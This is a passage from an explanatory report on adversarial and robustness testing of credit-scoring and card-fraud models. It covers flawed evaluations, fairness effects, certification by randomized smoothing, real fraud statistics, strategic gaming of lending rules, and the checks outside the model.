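The logistic regression result is stronger evidence of a fault. Its AUC rose from 0.898 to 0.947 under FGSM. If the attack had used that model's own gradients, AUC could only have fallen or stayed the same, because FGSM on a linear model moves every defaulter's logit towards approval. The researchers most likely calculated the altered test records on the model trained on clean data and reused them for the retrained models. The effect also persisted under PGD, which fits this explanation because Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared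 with many-step attacks.

If that is what happened, retraining must have reversed the sign of at least one weight in the logistic regression. Suppose, for example, that defaulters earn 2,500 dollars less than good borrowers on average, and the developers add 25,000 dollars to the income of one defaulter in five. In the new training data, defaulters earn 2,500 dollars more than good borrowers, so a high income becomes a sign of default. The retrained model assigns a higher risk to defaulters who overstate their income, but also to honest people who earn more. An attacker who knew about the new model would understate income instead.

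The improvement also appeared on a second dataset, from the lending platform Prosper. The neural network trained on FGSM examples had an AUC of 0.705 on clean loans and 0.811 on attacked ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues treat this result as support for their findings, but they used the same procedure, so the result would have the same fault. They also describe the improvement from DeepFool training as a genuine hardening of the decision boundary, but that improvement is doubtful because all three models trained that way had a slightly higher AUC under DeepFool than on clean data.

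The 0.980 therefore doesn't measure robustness, and the true figure for the transformer can't be above 0.901. Finding out how far below it is would mean attacking each retrained model afresh and, for each defaulter, keeping whichever version, attacked or original, the model scores as least risky. The salt-and-pepper results don't have this problem, because the noise doesn't depend on any model's gradients. Baviskar's gain from retraining is much smaller, about 0.008 of AUC under attack, and the retrained model still performs worse under attack than without it, as it should.

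### The "PGD paradox"

A similar puzzle in credit scoring is called the "PGD paradox". OwnYourAI's *The PGD Paradox in Credit Scoring*, a consultancy's summary of a research paper whose authors it does not name, describes tests on four credit datasets. Models were on average 15.08% more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. The summary suggests that PGD produces better-quality perturbations, which act as a kind of regularisation.

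A simpler explanation may be that the perturbations differed in size. FGSM changed features by up to 0.300, while PGD's largest changes were 0.176 to 0.180.

A PGD attack that does less damage than FGSM is one of the warning signs listed earlier. Here PGD seems to have used only 60% of its budget, perhaps because it took too few steps or its steps were too small, so the tests probably compared a small attack with a large one. On a linear model, moving every feature by 0.18 shifts the logit only 60% as far as moving every feature by 0.30.

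This also changes the meaning of the reported fairness problem. According to OwnYourAI, privileged groups "benefited" more from PGD than other groups, by an average of 7.57%. If PGD was just a smaller attack, this means privileged groups lost more accuracy when the perturbation grew from 0.18 to 0.30. A lender shouldn't act on either reading until someone repeats the test with enough PGD steps to use the full perturbation budget.

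### Attacking payments before the features are calculated

Fraud models present another difficulty for adversarial training, because most of their inputs summarize many payments. One feature might be the number of payments on a card in the past 24 hours. An attack that changes this number from 5 to 12 implies seven more payments, which would also change other features.

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by altering the payment itself and then updating the features that depend on it. The researchers, at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, used about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Their model used boosted trees and about 250 calculated features.

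Some features can be updated exactly when a payment is altered. If a card's payments in the past hour total 1,200 dollars and the fraudster cuts the current one from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. A change to the payment's time is harder to account for, because different payments then fall inside each time window. Recalculating the affected features in every training round would take too long, so the researchers trained separate models to estimate them for cards with few payments. For busy merchants, they used a table of hourly averages.

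They set the attack budget as a cost, with help from fraud experts. All the changes together cost 100:

| Change to the payment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number with the other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

Each round of training attacks a sample of the frauds, adds the attacked versions to the training data, and updates the trees. New attacks then test whether the updated model has improved. The attack tries many values for each feature and makes the change that lowers the fraud score most. It never accepts a change that raises the score, so the model can't do better under attack than without one, as Melo and colleagues point out. The Lending Club experiment lacked this safeguard.

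Performance was measured by partial AUC, which here is the average share of frauds caught at thresholds that flag no more than 1% of legitimate payments. Without any attack, the original model scored 0.42 and the retrained models did 4% to 7% worse, which would put them at about 0.39 or 0.40. Under moderate attacks, retraining prevented a drop of about 30%. Under the most aggressive attacks, the original model became useless, while the retrained ones kept working.

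Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how many fraudsters adapt. Suppose the retrained model performs equally well with and without an attack, while the original loses 30% of its performance on adapted frauds. If retraining lowers performance on unattacked data by 4%, the retrained model is better overall when more than 13% of frauds are adapted. If the loss is 7%, the threshold rises to 23%. Both thresholds would be higher if attacks also hurt the retrained model.

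The model trained without card changes resisted small attacks better than models trained on more expensive attacks, so a bank should train on the attacks it expects. Melo and colleagues describe their costs as illustrative. They also tested the models with the same kinds of change that they used in training, so a fraudster who used a different kind might do better against the retrained model than these results suggest.

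### Effects on different groups

A lender also needs to know who gains or loses from retraining. A model that looks fair on ordinary records can treat groups very differently once someone perturbs its inputs, according to *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested whether adversarial training helps. They used 45,222 records from Adult Income, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, rather than data from a lender. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, each three times, without using sex as an input. They then compared how often each model predicted a high income for men and for women. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for high earners and for everyone else. The gap is the share of men predicted to have a high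 income minus the share of women, in percentage points.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Gap, no attack | Gap, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 |
| Logistic regression, PGD | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Neural network, PGD | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 |

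PGD training prevented most of the gap's growth under attack but hardly changed the existing gap. It may also have worsened another kind of unfairness. Among people who actually had high incomes, the logistic regression correctly classified men more often than women, by 12.2 points after ordinary training and 17.3 after PGD training. Results varied by four or five points across the three runs, so this increase is uncertain.

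The training attack had a nominal budget of 0.3, but it took only ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so no feature could move by more than 0.10. Rivas and Frank state this limit. Their test attack could use its full budget, so the models resisted attacks three times as large as any they had trained on. Training with the full 0.3 might produce more robust models, but it might also reduce accuracy on unaltered records further.

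To reduce the original gap, Rivas and Frank limited the difference between the average scores of men and women. A middle setting cut the gap under attack to 9.2 points for the logistic regression and 9.6 for the network, but lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 and 3.1 points. Most of the reduction on unaltered records came from predicting high incomes for fewer men. For the logistic regression, the share of men predicted to have high incomes fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women rose by only 1.0. Among people who did have high incomes, both models now predicted this correctly more often for women than for men, by 3.0 and 8.7 points.

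A lender that narrowed its approval gap in the same way would do so mostly by rejecting more applicants from the group it used to favour. Before replacing a credit model with a retrained one, the lender should compare each group's approval and error rates under both models, on unaltered and attacked applications.

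## What the tests say about real-world robustness

An attack measures how a model responds to changes within a chosen budget, on a chosen set of records. How well the result predicts fraud losses or the model's behaviour in a recession depends on facts the attack does not measure.

### What follows from a fail or a pass

Suppose a validator attacks the applications of 1,000 defaulters whom the model correctly declined, and the attack flips ten decisions. This proves that the model approves some version of each of those ten applications within the perturbation budget. The validator still has to show that someone could submit those versions and that the lender would be wrong to approve them.

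The other 990 records are weaker evidence, because the attack may have missed changes that would have worked. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 published defences that later work had shown to be weaker than reported.

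Even an accurate attack success rate of 1% can mislead, because it is an average over past applicants. Gilmer and colleagues note that the standard test gives the attacker a randomly chosen record to start from. That fits an applicant who exaggerates, since they have to start from their own finances. A fraudster who invents identities can try several starting records and, after finding one that works, submit it 50 times under different names.

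### Guarantees that stop at the budget

Certified methods use a proof, instead of a failed attack, as evidence of robustness. An exact method determines whether any permitted change flips the decision. A conservative method either proves that none does or is inconclusive. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units by 2019. Niewzwaag and colleagues' credit network has 450 hidden units, so an exact check of a model that size may well be practical.

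Randomised smoothing is a conservative method that works with any classifier, including trees. It adds normally distributed noise to many copies of a record, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If a share *p* of the noisy copies gets that answer in a two-class problem, no change with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

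The declined applicant in the four-feature loan example had a logit of 0.20. With σ = 0.25, the model declines 69% of the noisy copies, so R = 0.25 × 0.496 = 0.124. This equals the distance to the threshold calculated earlier for DeepFool, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the two always match for a linear model. In practice, the validator has to estimate *p* by sampling. If the model declines 690 of 1,000 copies, the validator can be 95% confident that the radius is at least about 0.11.

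The certificate guarantees that the lender will still decline if the applicant overstates income by up to 7,600 dollars and changes nothing else. Changing the decision through income alone would take an overstatement of about 15,400 dollars. The guaranteed amount is lower because the same radius has to cover the most damaging combination of changes to all four features.

The certificate also covers only changes within its radius. The FGSM step with ε = 0.1 had an L2 length of 0.2, which was outside that radius, and it flipped the decision. Cohen and colleagues prove that no method could certify a larger radius from the noisy votes alone, because for every longer change there is some classifier with the same votes that changes its decision.

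An L∞ budget is harder to certify with randomized smoothing when there are many features. A change of 0.1 to each of 30 features has an L2 length of 0.55, so with σ = 0.25 the classifier must give the same label to about 98.6% of the noisy copies. If the attacker can change only four features, 79% is enough.

The proof applies to the smoothed model, so the lender would have to score noisy copies of every real application too. Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, a smoothed network from 2019 correctly classified 67% of unaltered images and had certified correct answers for 49% at a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 3, those figures fell to 44% and 12%. Those networks are now obsolete, but the trade-off remains. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still found no defence that combines scale, proof and practical robustness.

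A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. For example, if the model approves an applicant who will default, and does so by a wide margin, smoothing can certify the approval.

### The case against gradient attacks

Gilmer and colleagues object to the whole approach. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for instance, crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers accept the visible changes. Knocking over a stop sign is also easier than putting carefully designed stickers on it, a much-discussed attack on self-driving cars.

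Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. In a 2023 presentation of the work, Apruzzese and colleagues reported finding no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They also obtained about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 for which a security company's phishing detector had given uncertain results. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

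The phishing sample includes only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it misses any that fooled the detector completely. The incident database can include only attacks that somebody noticed and made public. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that the claim in their paper's title is unproven: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Larger and newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, studied 451,000 real phishing sites and found that some got past detectors just by removing or recolouring a logo. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the same objection for network intrusion detectors, whose gradients an outsider cannot see. It describes blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, as the most practical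 attack.

Some of the best-known examples of real-world attacks are weaker evidence of a threat than they seem. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

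The effort an attack takes is also hard to measure. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Query counts for Square Attack or HopSkipJump are therefore a poor measure of how much effort an experienced criminal would need to commit fraud.

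There is less research on payment fraud. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) write that researchers have largely ignored card-fraud detection and that it is still unclear how far attacks developed on images apply to security systems.

### Recorded fraud against lenders and payment firms

Fraud records show what criminals do instead. In the UK, the not-for-profit organisation Cifas runs a database in which banks, retailers, telecoms companies and others record suspected fraud. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) counts more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year. Over 242,000 were identity fraud, more than 106,000 involved customers misusing their own accounts, and more than 78,000 were account takeovers. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, 59% of them identity fraud.

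Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* reports that the Federal Trade Commission and its partners received 210,030 complaints in 2025 about identity theft involving loans or leases, and 597,770 involving credit cards. The loan and lease figure was about 176,000 in 2024, according to KPMG.

Lying about one's own finances is closer than identity fraud to what a perturbation test simulates, and it seems to be growing. Equifax Canada's *First-party fraud rose 31 per cent year-over-year* (2026), which compares the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, describes a growing share of risk from applicants who use their real identity but give false or exaggerated financial information. In the UK, however, Experian attributes 71% of confirmed application fraud in 2025 to identity fraud.

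The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reportedly suspects that fraudsters obtained about A$1 billion in home loans, partly by using AI-generated documents (Walsh, 2026, *Why Commonwealth Bank's $1 billion suspected loan fraud should change how we bank*). Two whistleblowers first alerted the bank, reportedly accusing a lender and a mortgage broker (Cyber Daily, 2026, *CBA self-reports to police over AI $1bn loan fraud*). The bank reportedly expects to recover a significant portion of the money, according to Information Age.

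The trend in synthetic identities, which combine real and invented details, is less clear. Cifas warns of growing concern about them, but UK filings for "false identity" fell by 35% in the first half of 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026*). The FBI counted 22,364 complaints about AI-related crime in 2025, with losses of $893 million (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). Some involved AI-made identity documents, but the total mainly reflects scams against the public, so it does not reliably indicate lenders' losses.

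A perturbation test covers only some of these frauds:

| Fraud | What the model receives | Does the test cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated income | The applicant's own record with one false entry | Yes, if the exaggeration is within the budget |
| Forged payslip | A false entry that the bank believes it has checked | Only if the test lets verified income change |
| Stolen identity | The real record of someone else, often a good borrower | No, because the record needs no alteration |
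| Synthetic identity | A partly or wholly invented record | Poorly, because there is no original record to alter |
| Account takeover | A thief's payments after the victim's real history | Partly, through the amount, time and device |

None of these reports identifies a gradient-based attack on a financial model, but such an attack could easily go unreported. The reports' categories describe what was false in an application, not how the fraudster chose the false values, and if nobody notices those values, the lender records an ordinary default.

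### What a worst-case test is still good for

How much the objection matters depends on how the bank uses the test. A white-box success rate is a poor forecast of fraud, but the test can help the bank find features that are too easy to exploit, which applicants can do without calculating a gradient. This takes little computation because a single gradient calculation covers every feature at once.

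The applicant who earned 64,000 dollars needed to overstate income by about 9,100 dollars to get approval. Someone who knows nothing about the model could add 3,000 dollars on the first application, 6,000 on the second and so on, and would succeed on the fourth. The lender may notice if one person's income rises with every application, but is less likely to notice if the applications come from four apparently unrelated people.

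Repeated applications work like the score-based and decision-based searches described earlier, only more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats attackers with and without gradients similarly. An attacker who cannot compute gradients tries random changes and keeps the best. When the attack had a gradient, trying more changes at each step brought only limited gains, because the attack had already used the gradient to find the important places.

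Automation could reduce the work such searches take. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) claims that one person with synthetic identities and a form-filling AI agent can now do the work of a ten-person loan-fraud ring. TransUnion sells fraud-prevention services and offers no measurement for this claim. Even if the claim is wrong, keeping a model secret offers limited protection, because anyone who can collect enough approvals and refusals can work out its rule.

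Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker has to move first, because the defender can train on examples of the attack. A bank that identifies a fraud ring's applications can train its model on them, although the ring can then change its approach.

The test is only as useful as its mutability mask, which freezes the columns an attacker is assumed to be unable to change. On one set of online payments, a mask removed almost all the feasible flips. Zeng and colleagues assume that borrowers cannot freely change credit-bureau records or account histories, which is reasonable for someone applying in their own name. However, Cifas expects criminals to use AI to build credible long-term profiles, and someone who has spent two years building a false credit history has changed columns that the mask freezes.

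### Gaming the rule and becoming a better risk

Strategic classification studies how people respond to the rule used to judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with more books do better. If the school uses the number of books to choose pupils, parents can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

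They describe this as a game with two players. The Jury publishes a classifier *f* that returns +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The Contestant, who knows *f*, may change their features from *x* to *y* at a cost c(x, y). Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant makes the change if

f(y) = 1 and c(x, y) < 2

When applicants can change their features to gain approval, the classifier's designer wants the decision on the changed features to match the correct decision for the original ones. The applicant's cost of making changes limits the attack, replacing ε, the fixed bound on perturbation size in standard adversarial tests. Applicants who would be approved anyway change nothing.

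A lender can allow for gaming in advance. Suppose only borrowers who earn at least 60,000 dollars repay, and applicants find it worthwhile to overstate their income by at most 10,000 dollars. A cut-off of 60,000 would also approve people who earn 50,000, so the lender raises it to 70,000, which only people who earn at least 60,000 can reach. The decisions are then correct only if creditworthy applicants also exaggerate when they need to, because the lender would refuse an honest applicant who earns 65,000.

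Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn such rules when the cost of a change has a fairly simple form, but proved that the general problem is computationally hard. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and a wrong estimate of its cost.

Their model judges everyone by their original features, so it cannot give credit for real improvement. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) separates improvement from faking and lets the lender check claims. In the paper's example, an applicant can earn a credential, fake income, or fake assets. Approval is worth 1, and an applicant caught faking loses the approval and pays a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. The table gives the cost of each route, including the expected loss from getting caught.

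| Route to approval | No checks | 5% chance of detection | 40% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loan applicant can either fake assets or earn a credential at a cost of 0.6. If the chance of detection is 5%, the applicant fakes the assets. At 20%, faking also costs 0.6 and is no longer the cheaper option, and at 40% the applicant earns the credential. This example shows why a yes-or-no mutability mask, which marks each feature as either changeable or fixed, is crude. How easy a feature is to fake depends partly on how often the lender checks it.

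A perturbation test cannot distinguish between these responses. Suppose three declined applicants each lower their reported card utilisation by 2.4 points, equivalent to reducing the median card debt by about 410 dollars. The first spends less and uses the savings to pay down the card. The second pays it down with 410 dollars borrowed from a relative just before the lender checks, and so owes as much as before. The third edits a bank statement. The model receives the same number and gives the same score in all three cases, but only the first applicant may have become a better risk.

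The test counts all three approvals as errors because it keeps the label from the original record. The lender cannot fully determine from past data whether they are errors, because it knows that the borrower defaulted with the original finances, but not whether the borrower would have defaulted if those finances had really improved.

Because of this ambiguity, adversarial training can harm honest customers. It adds the improved record to the training data with the label "charged off", so the model learns to give less weight to lower utilisation, even when the borrower has really paid off debt. Before retraining, a validator should therefore separate the flips that require a false statement from those a borrower could achieve by improving their finances.

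### Recessions, new products and data faults

A credit model that is robust to small perturbations may still perform poorly in a recession. A perturbation test changes borrowers' records and holds the outcomes fixed, but in a recession, borrowers with the same records become more likely to default.

In the invented portfolio of 10,000 loans, the cut-off is a 25% chance of default. If a recession doubles every applicant's odds of default, each applicant's score stays the same, but a score of 0.143 now corresponds to a 25% chance. About 2,440 approved applicants have scores between 0.143 and 0.25. In normal times, about 470 of them default and the lender earns about 1.1 million dollars on the group. In the recession, about 780 default and the lender loses about 1.4 million. In the earlier attack, the lender lost 660,000 dollars when all 110 defaulters who could gain from lying did so. The recession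 loss involves no altered records, so even a perfect robustness certificate would not have revealed the risk.

Small changes in the population can fall within the perturbation budget. If inflation raised the average income in the Lending Club data by 5%, the increase would be about $3,700, or 0.06 standard deviations. A model that resists every change of up to 0.1 standard deviations will make few new errors because of this shift alone. The guarantee no longer holds if the shift exceeds that budget or if a given income no longer indicates the same risk.

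Data faults often exceed the perturbation budget. If a supplier starts to send monthly incomes instead of annual ones, an income of 64,000 dollars becomes 5,333, a fall of 0.95 standard deviations, which is more than nine times an ε of 0.1. A validator can simulate such faults directly by changing units, deleting columns or replacing missing values with zeros. Attacks may also miss failures on a new product, because its customers may be unlike any in the test set and an attack searches only near the records it starts from.

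Direct evidence on credit models is scarce. Baviskar's comparison of calm and stressed markets is inconclusive because its models had a perfect AUC before the attack. Phishing research shows more clearly how much ordinary change can matter. Ji and colleagues retrained seven detectors and found that performance was 20.7% lower on real phishing sites than on the curated datasets used to develop such tools. One reason was that companies redesign their websites and logos, but some detectors compare sites with a fixed list of old designs. One detector caught 78% of phishing sites but also flagged 93% of legitimate ones. A bank should therefore test a credit model on later years, other regions and past downturns, whatever the result of the attack.

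### Checks outside the model

A fraudster has to get past the whole lending process, of which the model is only one part. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. A lender can similarly limit repeated applications first, then check identity and documents, and have a person review suspicious cases.

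These checks can reduce the loss without changing the model. If all 110 defaulters in the example overstate their income and payslip checks catch 80% of them, 22 get through and the loss falls from 660,000 dollars to 132,000. If convincing forgeries reduce the catch rate to 40%, 66 get through and the lender loses 396,000 dollars. The validator should therefore test the document checks too, particularly if the mutability mask treats income as fixed because the lender verifies it.

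Using several checks adds protection only if they fail independently. A dishonest broker who supplies both the application and the payslip can make them agree, so comparing the two reveals nothing. Confirmation directly from the employer or tax authority would be harder to fake. An expert interviewed by Information Age suggests searching all customer documents for signs of AI-generated text and checking whether they cluster around particular brokers. This could expose an organised scheme even if each application looks normal on its own.

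Human reviewers can notice combinations that no rule covers, such as an income that does not fit the applicant's employment status or declared expenses, an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues. But reviewers usually see only the cases the system sends them. If it sends only borderline scores, an applicant who lies enough to score well avoids review, so the lender should also check a random sample of clear approvals.

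The perturbation test can help decide which claims to verify first. In the model that Ebrahimi and Franceschetti propose, the cost of faking feature *j* is

g · cⱼ / wⱼ + pⱼ · Δ

where *g* is how far the applicant's score falls short, cⱼ the cost of faking one unit, wⱼ the feature's weight, pⱼ the chance of detection and Δ the loss if caught. A feature with a large weight that costs little to fake needs the most checking. The input gradient supplies the weight, while the bank's fraud investigators are better placed to estimate the cost.

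Because checks sometimes lead lenders to accuse honest people, more checking is not always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that overall welfare is highest when the lender checks just enough to make faking unprofitable. Their model also predicts that a lender that does not bear the harm from false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, whereas the public would be better off with more checks and milder penalties.
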